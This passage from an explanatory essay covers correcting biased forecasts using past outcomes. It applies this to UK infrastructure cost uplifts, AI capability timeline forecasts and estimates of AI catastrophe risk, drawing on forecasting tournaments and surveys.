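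A generous budget can also raise a project's cost. Suppose a project is estimated at £100 million and would cost £120 million under tight control, but a 30% uplift gives it a budget of £130 million. If the managers spend all of it, the forecast looks perfect, but the public has paid £10 million too much. A close match between budgets and costs is therefore weak evidence that an uplift was the right size.

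Under the government's Green Book, officials use the uplifted cost to decide whether a project is worth building, but normally hold the extra sum in a central reserve, outside the project's budget. This should reduce the temptation to spend it, though managers who know about the reserve can still ask for the money.

### How evidence about a project can lower its uplift

The *Transport Appraisal Review*, by a panel advising the department, calls estimates of optimism bias "of little value unless they accurately differentiate between projects". This criticism is fair when officials are choosing between two roads, because a 23% uplift reduces the ratio of benefits to costs by the same proportion for both. But the uplift can still change whether officials decide to build either road. In another of the department's examples, a road has benefits of £200 million and a base cost of £95 million. The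 uplift lowers the ratio from 2.1 to 1.7, and the record of past overruns implies about a 26% chance that it will fall below 1.5.

Forecasters can use details of the project by predicting its overrun directly and then moving the prediction towards the class average. Suppose the class average is 35% and the project team predicts 10%, citing a simple design and good ground conditions. If past overruns differed from the class average by only 40% as much as teams predicted, the uplift should be 35 − 0.4 × 25, or 25%. The 40% has to come from a record of earlier predictions, because otherwise the team could choose a figure that gives the uplift it wants.

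Under HM Treasury's approach, the uplift falls as the project team prevents specific risks. In its *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations*, a non-standard civil engineering project has a base cost of £100 million and an uplift of £66 million. The team spends £10 million on a measure that fully prevents a £30 million risk. This raises the base cost to £110 million and lowers the uplift to £36 million, so the total falls from £166 million to £146 million.

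Subtracting the full £30 million reduces the uplift too much unless the problem was certain to happen. An average overrun includes each risk only in proportion to how often it occurred. If the problem had a 50% chance of happening, preventing it removes £15 million of expected cost, so the uplift should fall to £51 million and the total to £161 million. If the 66% came from projects that rarely faced this problem, the reduction should be smaller still.

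The transport department accepts a lower uplift if the promoter has a large record of similar schemes, has allowed for unforeseen risks and has had independent experts check the costs. It may require a higher uplift for a novel scheme, because the standard class may not include its risks.

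## Correcting AI timelines from a handful of resolved predictions

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability. The most debated timelines are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Nobody can yet check these forecasts against the date AGI arrived, because forecasters don't agree that it exists. The forecasts that can be checked are mostly shorter-term ones about test scores, company revenue and similar quantities, nearly all from the last few years. British officials can base a railway uplift on 355 past projects, but a group of AI forecasters may have only four relevant outcomes, and a single unexpected advance may have decided all of them.

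### Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months. The superforecasters had proven records on other subjects, mainly geopolitics. Participants forecast and discussed the questions in four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that made others more accurate. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

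By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
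| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is the probability of progress at least as fast as what occurred, and the forecasts were roughly bell-shaped, then the outcomes were on average about 1.4 standard deviations beyond the superforecasters' central forecasts and about 0.7 beyond the experts'. If the four results were independent, the standard error of the average would be 0.5, and chance would be unlikely to explain the superforecasters' error. But all four results depend on how quickly language models improved after 2022. If one surprise caused all four errors, the standard error would be 1, and chance could plausibly explain an average error of 1.4.

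The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The error on AI therefore doesn't reflect a general pessimism about technology, and an offset learned from all 38 questions would have mixed underestimates of AI progress with overestimates of climate technology.

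An earlier tournament, run by the forecasting site Metaculus for the funder Open Philanthropy, shows the same problem within AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the 69 of its 111 questions that had resolved. Prieto found no bias across these questions as a whole, but forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, while forecasts of computing power and numbers of research papers were too high. A single offset would have been close to zero and corrected neither error. Prieto also doubts that some of these quantities are very informative about AI. For example, the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers covers machines that mostly run numerical simulations.

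### One year of forecasts from the AI Digest survey

The website AI Digest asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, helped analyse the 421 participants' answers. Most participants had five years or less of experience in AI, and half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Quantity | When forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast minus outcome |
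|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | −$14.4bn |
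| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | +1.4 points |

Across the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was too low by an average of 6.6 points, with a standard error of 6 points even if the errors are independent. Correcting each forecast by the average error on the other three would have raised mean squared error by 28%, because the errors varied too much between benchmarks for an offset estimated from some to improve forecasts of the others.

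Revenue is the largest miss, and only 58% of the participants' 80% intervals contained the outcome. Part of the miss came from the survey itself, because its starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the end-of-year figure at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the later starting point. Measured as a ratio, the outdated figure accounts for about half of the error. A forecaster who nearly doubled the next revenue forecast to match this miss would overcorrect if the next survey gave an up-to-date starting figure.

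The survey also tested whether short-term accuracy could show whose timelines to trust. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). A forecaster can predict next year's benchmark scores well and still be wrong about what those scores imply for AGI.

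### Forecasts of how long a task AI can do

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, LEAP, of 339 experts who make forecasts about AI every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. One question is about the time horizon, a measure developed by the evaluation organisation METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also by METR, defines it as the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent would complete with a given probability. An agent with an 80% horizon of three hours would succeed on 80% of tasks that take an expert three hours.

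The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

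The forecasters had allowed for little more than one doubling in eight months. Horizons had recently been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and continuing that trend would have given about six hours. Benjamin Todd, a writer on the panel, had forecast six hours. In October he considered his forecast on track (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd, 2026).

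Forecasts of FrontierMath scores and AI company revenue were also too low in Todd's comparisons. He had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, which was more bullish than most of the panel, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Forecasts for GDP and employment were more accurate, as most forecasters had expected no large effects by now and Todd reports none.

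### What company leaders predicted

Heads of AI companies have a motive to predict early dates, which attract investors and staff. Todd finds that they were almost the only group whose forecasts were too optimistic, and only slightly so. He suggests that events they predicted would take six months took six to 18 months. In the table, each wait runs from the date of the statement to the latest date consistent with it.

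| Prediction | Predicted wait | Result | Actual wait divided by predicted wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | 20 months | Not by the deadline | More than 1 |
| Sam Altman, January 2025: AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | 12 months | Disputed; coding agents were in wide use by April 2026 | At most about 1.3 if coding agents count |
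| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | 6 months | Probably not by the deadline; disputed | Probably more than 1 |
| Dario Amodei, January 2026: AI does most of software engineers' work in six to twelve months | 12 months | Deadline is January 2027 | Unresolved |

Musk's claim comes from inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, Amodei's earlier claim from *2025 in AI predictions*, and Amodei's later one from Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings*. None of the four predictions has an arrival date that everyone accepts, so they can't be used to estimate the delay precisely.

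AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) looks stricter. By August 2026 the site had settled five of its 12 predictions and counted one as a hit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, made the correct prediction when he bet that AI would win a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal by 2025. One of the misses was by the academic Geoffrey Hinton. Only the other three, which are the first three in the table, came from company leaders. The site counts all three as misses but doesn't estimate how late each event was.

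Collecting the "loudest public predictions", as the site does, can make an unbiased source look optimistic. Suppose a leader makes ten predictions with no average bias, and the logarithm of the actual wait divided by the predicted wait has a standard deviation of 0.8. If a journalist remembers only the three that proved most overoptimistic, those three will typically have taken 2.3 times as long as predicted. If loudness has a correlation of 0.5 with overoptimism, the three loudest will still have taken about 1.5 times as long as predicted. Successes can also go unlisted. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw AI's recent progress in mathematics, but Schmidt's prediction isn't among the five settled ones.

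Grading adds another source of error. In 2016 Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The Ledger grades this by the number of radiologists, which rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows that his advice to stop training radiologists was bad, but not how well AI reads scans. The grade for Amodei's claim about code depends on whose code is counted. A commenter on *2025 in AI predictions* thought he was probably wrong but that the true share might still be high. Altman's November 2023 remark that AGI "could be" achieved by 2025 is marked wrong on inhumain's list, although "could be" is hardly a forecast that it will happen.

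### A hypothetical correction based on waiting times

Forecasts of dates are easier to correct as ratios than as differences. An event that arrives two years late is a serious error for a two-year forecast and a small one for a 30-year forecast. Let

r = ln(actual wait / predicted wait)

This is the forecast error on a logarithmic scale with the sign reversed, so a positive r means the event came later than predicted. For example, r is 0.69 if an event takes twice as long as predicted and −0.69 if it takes half as long.

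As a hypothetical example, suppose that three events each took twice as long as a source predicted, and that the source now predicts another event in two years. Individual values of r vary around the source's average with a standard deviation of 0.8. Averages vary between sources with a standard deviation of 0.4, around a prior mean of zero. The shrinkage formula then gives the share of the observed average to use:

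0.4² / (0.4² + 0.8²/3) = 0.16 / 0.373 = 0.43

The corrected r is 0.43 × 0.69, or about 0.30, so the forecaster should multiply the wait by about 1.35. The two-year claim becomes a median of about 2.7 years, compared with the four years that the full average would give.

The uncertainty comes from the source's average, which still has a variance of 0.16 × (1 − 0.43) = 0.09, and from the new event, which adds 0.64. The total variance of 0.73 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.86 and an 80% range of about 0.9 to 8 years. A longer record would narrow this range only slightly. Even if the forecaster knew for certain that the source's events typically took twice as long as predicted, the range would still be 1.4 to 11 years.

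Few AI forecasters have resolved predictions, so the analyst has to estimate the spread between sources by judgement. A spread of 0.2 instead of 0.4 gives a corrected wait of 2.2 years, and a spread of 0.8 gives 3.4 years.

Even the individual spread of 0.8 may be too small for long forecasts. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, the wait was about a seventeenth as long as predicted, which gives an r of −2.8.

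### Predictions that have not come true yet

All three events in the example had happened. As with unfinished building projects, leaving out predictions of events that have not happened yet makes a source look less optimistic than it is.

Suppose a source predicts that each of many events will happen in two years, but the median wait is four years, with the same spread of 0.8. After four years, half of the events have happened, with an average wait of only 2.1 years (using the geometric mean, which suits ratios). An analyst who looked only at those events would conclude that the source was almost unbiased, even though the median wait for all the events is twice the prediction.

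Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, avoids this error. The analyst uses the probability of the exact waiting time for each event that has happened, and the probability of waiting at least as long as it has so far for each event that hasn't. The analyst then finds the bias that best fits both kinds of data and the prior.

In this example, the source whose three events each took twice as long as predicted has also made a fourth two-year prediction, which has still not come true after six years. The table shows the correction for a new two-year claim under three treatments of that fourth prediction.

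| Treatment of the overdue prediction | Corrected median wait |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 2.7 years |
| Pretend the event happened today | 3.0 years |
| Use survival analysis | 3.2 years |

The middle treatment still understates the delay, since the real wait will be longer than six years. A prediction that isn't due yet, such as Amodei's from January 2026, provides much less information. Ordinary waiting-time models also assume that every event eventually happens, but some may never happen. The median LEAP expert gives a 20% chance that most of the panel will not agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so a model of AGI dates needs a separate probability for that case.

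The same selection affects the impression that nearly everyone has underestimated AI. If AI passes a test in 2026, we know that a forecast of 2040 was too late, but we can't know that such a forecast was too early until 2040 has passed. The mathematics forecast stands out as a large error in Todd's comparison partly because AI seems to have solved such a problem already. Other milestones in the same survey may arrive later than researchers expected, but nobody can count those errors yet.

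Forecasts for the current year have the same asymmetry until December. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, scored ten of her 2026 predictions in mid-August. She had given five milestones an 80% chance and five harder ones a 20% chance. AI had clearly or probably reached three of the easier milestones, including those involving a video game and the hardest problem at the Mathematical Olympiad, and arguably one of the harder ones. Her probabilities implied an expected four easier milestones and one harder one by the end of the year, so the count showed no bias. But she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

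### Ten statements may contain one prediction

According to inhumain's list, Musk predicted in December 2023 that AGI would arrive by 2025, repeated much the same claim in April 2024, and moved the date to 2026 that November. Counting the first two predictions as separate misses would give double weight to one belief about the same event.

As with correlated experts, n predictions whose errors have a correlation of ρ count as only n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. If the errors for the three past events in the example have a correlation of 0.5, the three predictions count as 1.5, and the corrected wait falls from 2.7 years to 2.4. If they are one prediction repeated three times, they count as one, and the corrected wait falls to 2.3 years.

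Different forecasters can also rely on the same evidence. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collects responses from several forecasters who moved their dates earlier after that report, and notes that many sceptics remain. If the estimate is wrong, the forecasters who relied on it will all be wrong in the same direction, and their November forecasts will amount to little more than one independent error, even though they look like several.

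### An offset of decades without any outcomes

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* tries to estimate the bias of AI timelines without waiting for outcomes. People who think human-level AI is near are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who think it is very near are more likely to work on AGI. Experts would then be too optimistic on average even if their work did not mislead them.

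In a collection of past predictions, AGI researchers gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, who gave dates several decades earlier than people outside the field. AI Impacts takes these gaps as a rough upper limit on the selection bias. Because most published predictions come from the more optimistic groups, it concludes that they are probably too early "by roughly decades".

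Like the gaps between pollsters before an election, these gaps show only relative bias. AI Impacts argues that the smaller, self-selected group should have most of the bias. Suppose AGI researchers' forecasts are 20 years earlier than those of other AI researchers, one AI researcher in ten works on AGI, and the field as a whole is right on average. The AGI researchers would then be 18 years too early and the rest two years too late. But this assumes that the whole field is unbiased, which is what the analyst needs to find out. AI Impacts acknowledges that differences in the groups' expertise could also explain the gaps.

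The record since then doesn't support an offset of decades. In 2016 researchers asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach 32 milestones, and *Through a Glass Darkly*, a later review in Asterisk, judged the overall result "just right". The researchers surveyed in December 2024 seem to have predicted that a famous mathematical problem would be solved about 28 years later than it was, so adding two decades to their date would have increased the error to about 48 years. In the XPT, the domain experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the AI results that occurred. Todd's company leaders were too early, but only by months. At least on near-term questions, the people closest to the technology seem to have had relevant knowledge that others lacked.

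These tests don't settle how forecasts of human-level AI are biased, which is what AI Impacts set out to correct. But the gaps between groups have changed. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median LEAP expert expects it in 2050, three years later than the median superforecaster. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, so the groups are not the same as before, but an offset based on the old gaps would no longer match current disagreements.

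### Changing definitions and faster progress

Several of the forecasts in this section use different definitions of advanced AI:

- Musk's definition of AGI is an AI smarter than any single human.
- The AI Digest survey asked about unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- LEAP's AGI has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agree.
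- An XPT question depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

An error measured under one definition can't be subtracted from a forecast that uses another. A source that changes its definition between predictions may also appear to have corrected its optimism when it has only picked an easier or harder target.

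The direction of a forecast's error can depend on which outcome is measured. Time horizons on METR's tests have grown faster than most forecasters expected. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam finds that, at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Forecasts may therefore need correcting towards faster progress on benchmarks but slower progress on useful work. METR's November tests also found weaker results on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

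METR's time horizon measure also changes. In January 2026 METR expanded its test from 170 to 228 tasks (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that the estimated doubling time is robust, but that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is nearly five months of progress if horizons double every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

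Measurement uncertainty makes Cotra's own forecast hard to score. In January 2026, she predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too low (Cotra, 2026). But the 95% interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and 24 hours was already above the level at which METR considered its measurements reliable. Her forecast seemed too low, but it was unclear by how much.

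Progress has also sped up, which makes older records misleading. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Suppose a source predicts that three doublings will take 315 days. At the historical rate they take 630 days, so the analyst starts doubling the source's predicted waits. The source then makes the same prediction when horizons are doubling every 135 days, and the three doublings take 405 days. The uncorrected forecast of 315 days is 90 days too early, while the corrected forecast of 630 days is 225 days too late.

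The correction to *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that describes a very fast takeoff in AI abilities, also changed quickly, even though it avoided the hit-or-miss problem by measuring pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which implies waits 1.5 times as long. In July they revised this to about 75%, or waits 1.3 times as long. Revenue, however, was ahead of the scenario. According to Todd, the scenario projected annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

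By November, the scenario's error had changed direction on another measure. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. METR's estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, but someone who had stretched all of the scenario's dates by half in February would have moved this one in the wrong direction.

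A source's earlier forecasts may reveal little about its current ones, as the same group's dates for full automation show. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the group added coding speed-ups and revenue to its methods in August. By November all of them expected an AI that could replace a company's researchers to arrive in 2027. None of these predictions has resolved, and both the method and the milestone have changed.

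### Whether any record supports a number

No source's track record supports a numerical correction to its AGI date. Predictions of AGI by 2025 failed, but they came from a few people who often repeated themselves, and a missed deadline gives only a lower limit on the delay. Forecasts with later dates haven't resolved, and the short-term record doesn't show whose long-term dates are more accurate.

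For events predicted within the next year or two, the evidence favours a somewhat longer wait than company leaders claim. Todd's range of one to three times the stated wait is a reasonable summary, though he chose it after seeing the results. If the true factor is about 1.3 and individual errors have a spread of 0.8, an offset estimated from past outcomes needs about nine independent ones to do as well as no correction. The table has three claims past their deadlines, each from a different person. A forecaster who multiplies a leader's stated wait by 1.3 is therefore relying mostly on judgement and should keep a range as wide as the one in the hypothetical example.

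Superforecasters and general expert panels have a clearer tendency to underestimate AI performance on benchmarks, but their misses come from a few years of unexpectedly fast progress. Applying an offset based on those years means assuming that the next surprise will be as large and in the same direction. An extrapolation of the recent trend is a better check, because anyone can calculate it before the outcome is known and update it when progress slows. In the XPT, individual forecasters failed to beat trend extrapolation across all the resolved questions, and even the group medians didn't outperform it.

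Cotra decided not to correct her larger forecasts mechanically. She had picked milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and AI tends to be better at tasks like that. Reaching them early is therefore weaker evidence about when AI will automate research, and she did not think she necessarily had to raise her probability that this would happen within the year.

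## What can be corrected in AI risk estimates without outcomes

Nobody can calculate the average error in estimates of AI catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Recalibrating in log-odds fails too, because a logistic regression fitted only to events that did not happen would push every estimate towards zero, whoever made it.

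### Why survival so far is weak evidence

Participants in the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, also estimated the risk of AI catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and of AI extinction, which included any fall in the population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar gives the median estimates in a post written with the tournament's organisers. The post lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered these questions, so the two totals are probably swapped.

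| AI risk | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

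Both groups place nearly all of the AI risk after 2030, so the years since 2022 hardly test their estimates. Suppose someone considers the two groups' catastrophe estimates equally likely to be right. The chance of reaching 2030 without an AI catastrophe is 99.65% by the experts' estimate and 99.99% by the superforecasters'. By Bayes' rule, reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would lower the probability that the experts are right from 50% to 49.9%. Reaching 2050 without one would lower it to 48.9%, and reaching 2100 only to 47.3%.

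### Ordinary track records barely test small probabilities

A forecaster's record on other subjects is also little help in correcting their estimates of AI risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One always states the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so greatly exaggerates the rarest risks. They calculate that the first forecaster would have to answer about a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion questions.

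In that calculation, the forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough with the logarithmic score. Testing them only on rare events would take even fewer. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to events that really have a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none of 300 independent events will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling such exaggeration undetectable, but nobody has 300 resolved questions about threats comparable to advanced AI.

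A short record can also favor the opposite error, underestimating the risk. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere considers a world with a 2% chance of a large catastrophe each year. There is a two-in-three chance that none happens in 20 years, and if none does, a forecaster who always said 0% will have a better score than one who correctly said 2%.

### Short-run accuracy did not show whose risk estimates to trust

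The XPT's organisers hoped that accuracy on questions resolving within a few years would help them judge long-run estimates. Once the first 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy with their beliefs about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that skill and risk estimates are unrelated. Even with all 169 participants, the 95% margin of error on a correlation is about ±0.15. The 38 questions also measure skill imperfectly. If 30% of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as only about 0.16. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament also differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations.

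Many of the questions also concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. Forecasters who habitually expect little change would have scored well on these questions, but the same habit might be a serious mistake about a technology that could transform the world by 2100. If accurate forecasters had given lower risk estimates, this habit could have explained both their accuracy and their low estimates.

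Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no outcome is likely to prove them wrong soon. Two people with nearly the same short-run forecasts will get nearly the same scores on them, even if they disagree widely about 2100.

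*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that stating probabilities makes people accountable because others can track who predicts AI progress well. Such tracking works for AI progress, but the XPT gives no reason to think that the people who predict it well also give the best estimates of extinction risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still describes extending track-record methods to long-horizon questions as an open problem.

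### The direction of interest-driven bias is disputed

Researchers can estimate the direction of analysts' bias in earnings forecasts from past errors, but they have to infer the direction of bias in AI risk estimates from forecasters' conflicting motives.

An AI company's leaders may gain from warnings of catastrophe, which imply that their product is powerful and may encourage rules that burden smaller rivals. They also have reason to assure customers and regulators that the product is safe. Investors profit when people believe in AI's power but lose if fear leads to restrictions. Critics known for dismissing the risk would lose some credibility by raising their estimates. These motives are plausible, but there are no outcomes from which to measure their effects on the estimates.

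The case that estimates are too high is strongest for people who work on the problem. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, suggests that AI safety researchers may want to believe they are saving humanity rather than fixing software. Narayanan and Kapoor add that self-selection among AI researchers may bias their timelines and inflate their risk estimates, and that a high estimate of doom has become a sign of commitment among safety researchers. They suspect that forecasters are self-selected in a similar way. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quotes the XPT report as finding that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup. The effective altruism movement treats AI risk as a priority.

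Other biases push estimates down. titotal mentions the tendency to assume that the future will resemble the present and the wish to avoid distressing information. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive and set them aside because they think the burden of proof falls on advocates who use high estimates to justify restricting people's freedom. That argument is about who has to justify a policy, so it doesn't establish which way the estimates are wrong.

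The corrected estimate depends largely on the assumed direction of the bias. Suppose a source puts the risk at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The corrected probability is 3.6% if the source overstated the odds by a factor of three, and 25% if it understated them by the same factor. The corrections don't cancel even if the two directions are equally likely, because the average of 3.6% and 25% is 14.3%.

Comparing groups of forecasters doesn't reveal the direction of their bias. The experts' odds of human extinction from AI by 2100 are about eight times the superforecasters'. Using this factor to correct one group's odds assumes that the other group is right.

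### Changing the question format moved estimates by a factor of 600,000

The original XPT report also describes a survey of 912 college graduates, in a passage that titotal quotes. When asked for percentages, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to give their answers in the form "1 in X". The median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI.

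For AI, that is a factor of about 600,000, compared with a factor of eight between the experts and the superforecasters. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show how much each contributed. titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, in which people start from a number they already have in mind and adjust too little. The tiny numbers associated with lightning deaths and lottery odds could make answers too low, while asking for a percentage could make them too high, because people seldom use percentages below 1% in everyday life.

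The survey covered members of the public. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, thought the format probably affected tournament participants less, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even if the effect on experts were only a thousandth as large, changing the format would still move their estimates by a factor of 600. The institute's research director says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

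An offset for motive can't close the gap between the public's two answers. Dividing the odds by eight would reduce 2% to about 0.25% and 1 in 30 million to 1 in 240 million, so the answers would still differ by about the same factor. An offset would also apply only to estimates obtained with the same format and examples as those used to calculate it.

Analysts could measure part of an expert's bias by asking about rare events whose frequencies are known. In an example from titotal, a man who knows little about volcanoes puts the chance of a huge eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano within 50 years at 5%, because a lower figure would feel overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high. By asking an expert many such questions in the same format as the AI question, analysts could find out whether the expert generally inflates small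 probabilities. This would not reveal any additional bias specific to AI.

### Near-term questions on which the camps disagree

Another approach is to find events in the next few years that would change people's estimates. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an eight-week collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in spring 2023 between 11 experts concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The participants were chosen for their disagreement, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped to find the concerned group, so neither group's median represents a wider profession.

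The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse without recovery) by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Not all of these small changes came from the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the increased attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

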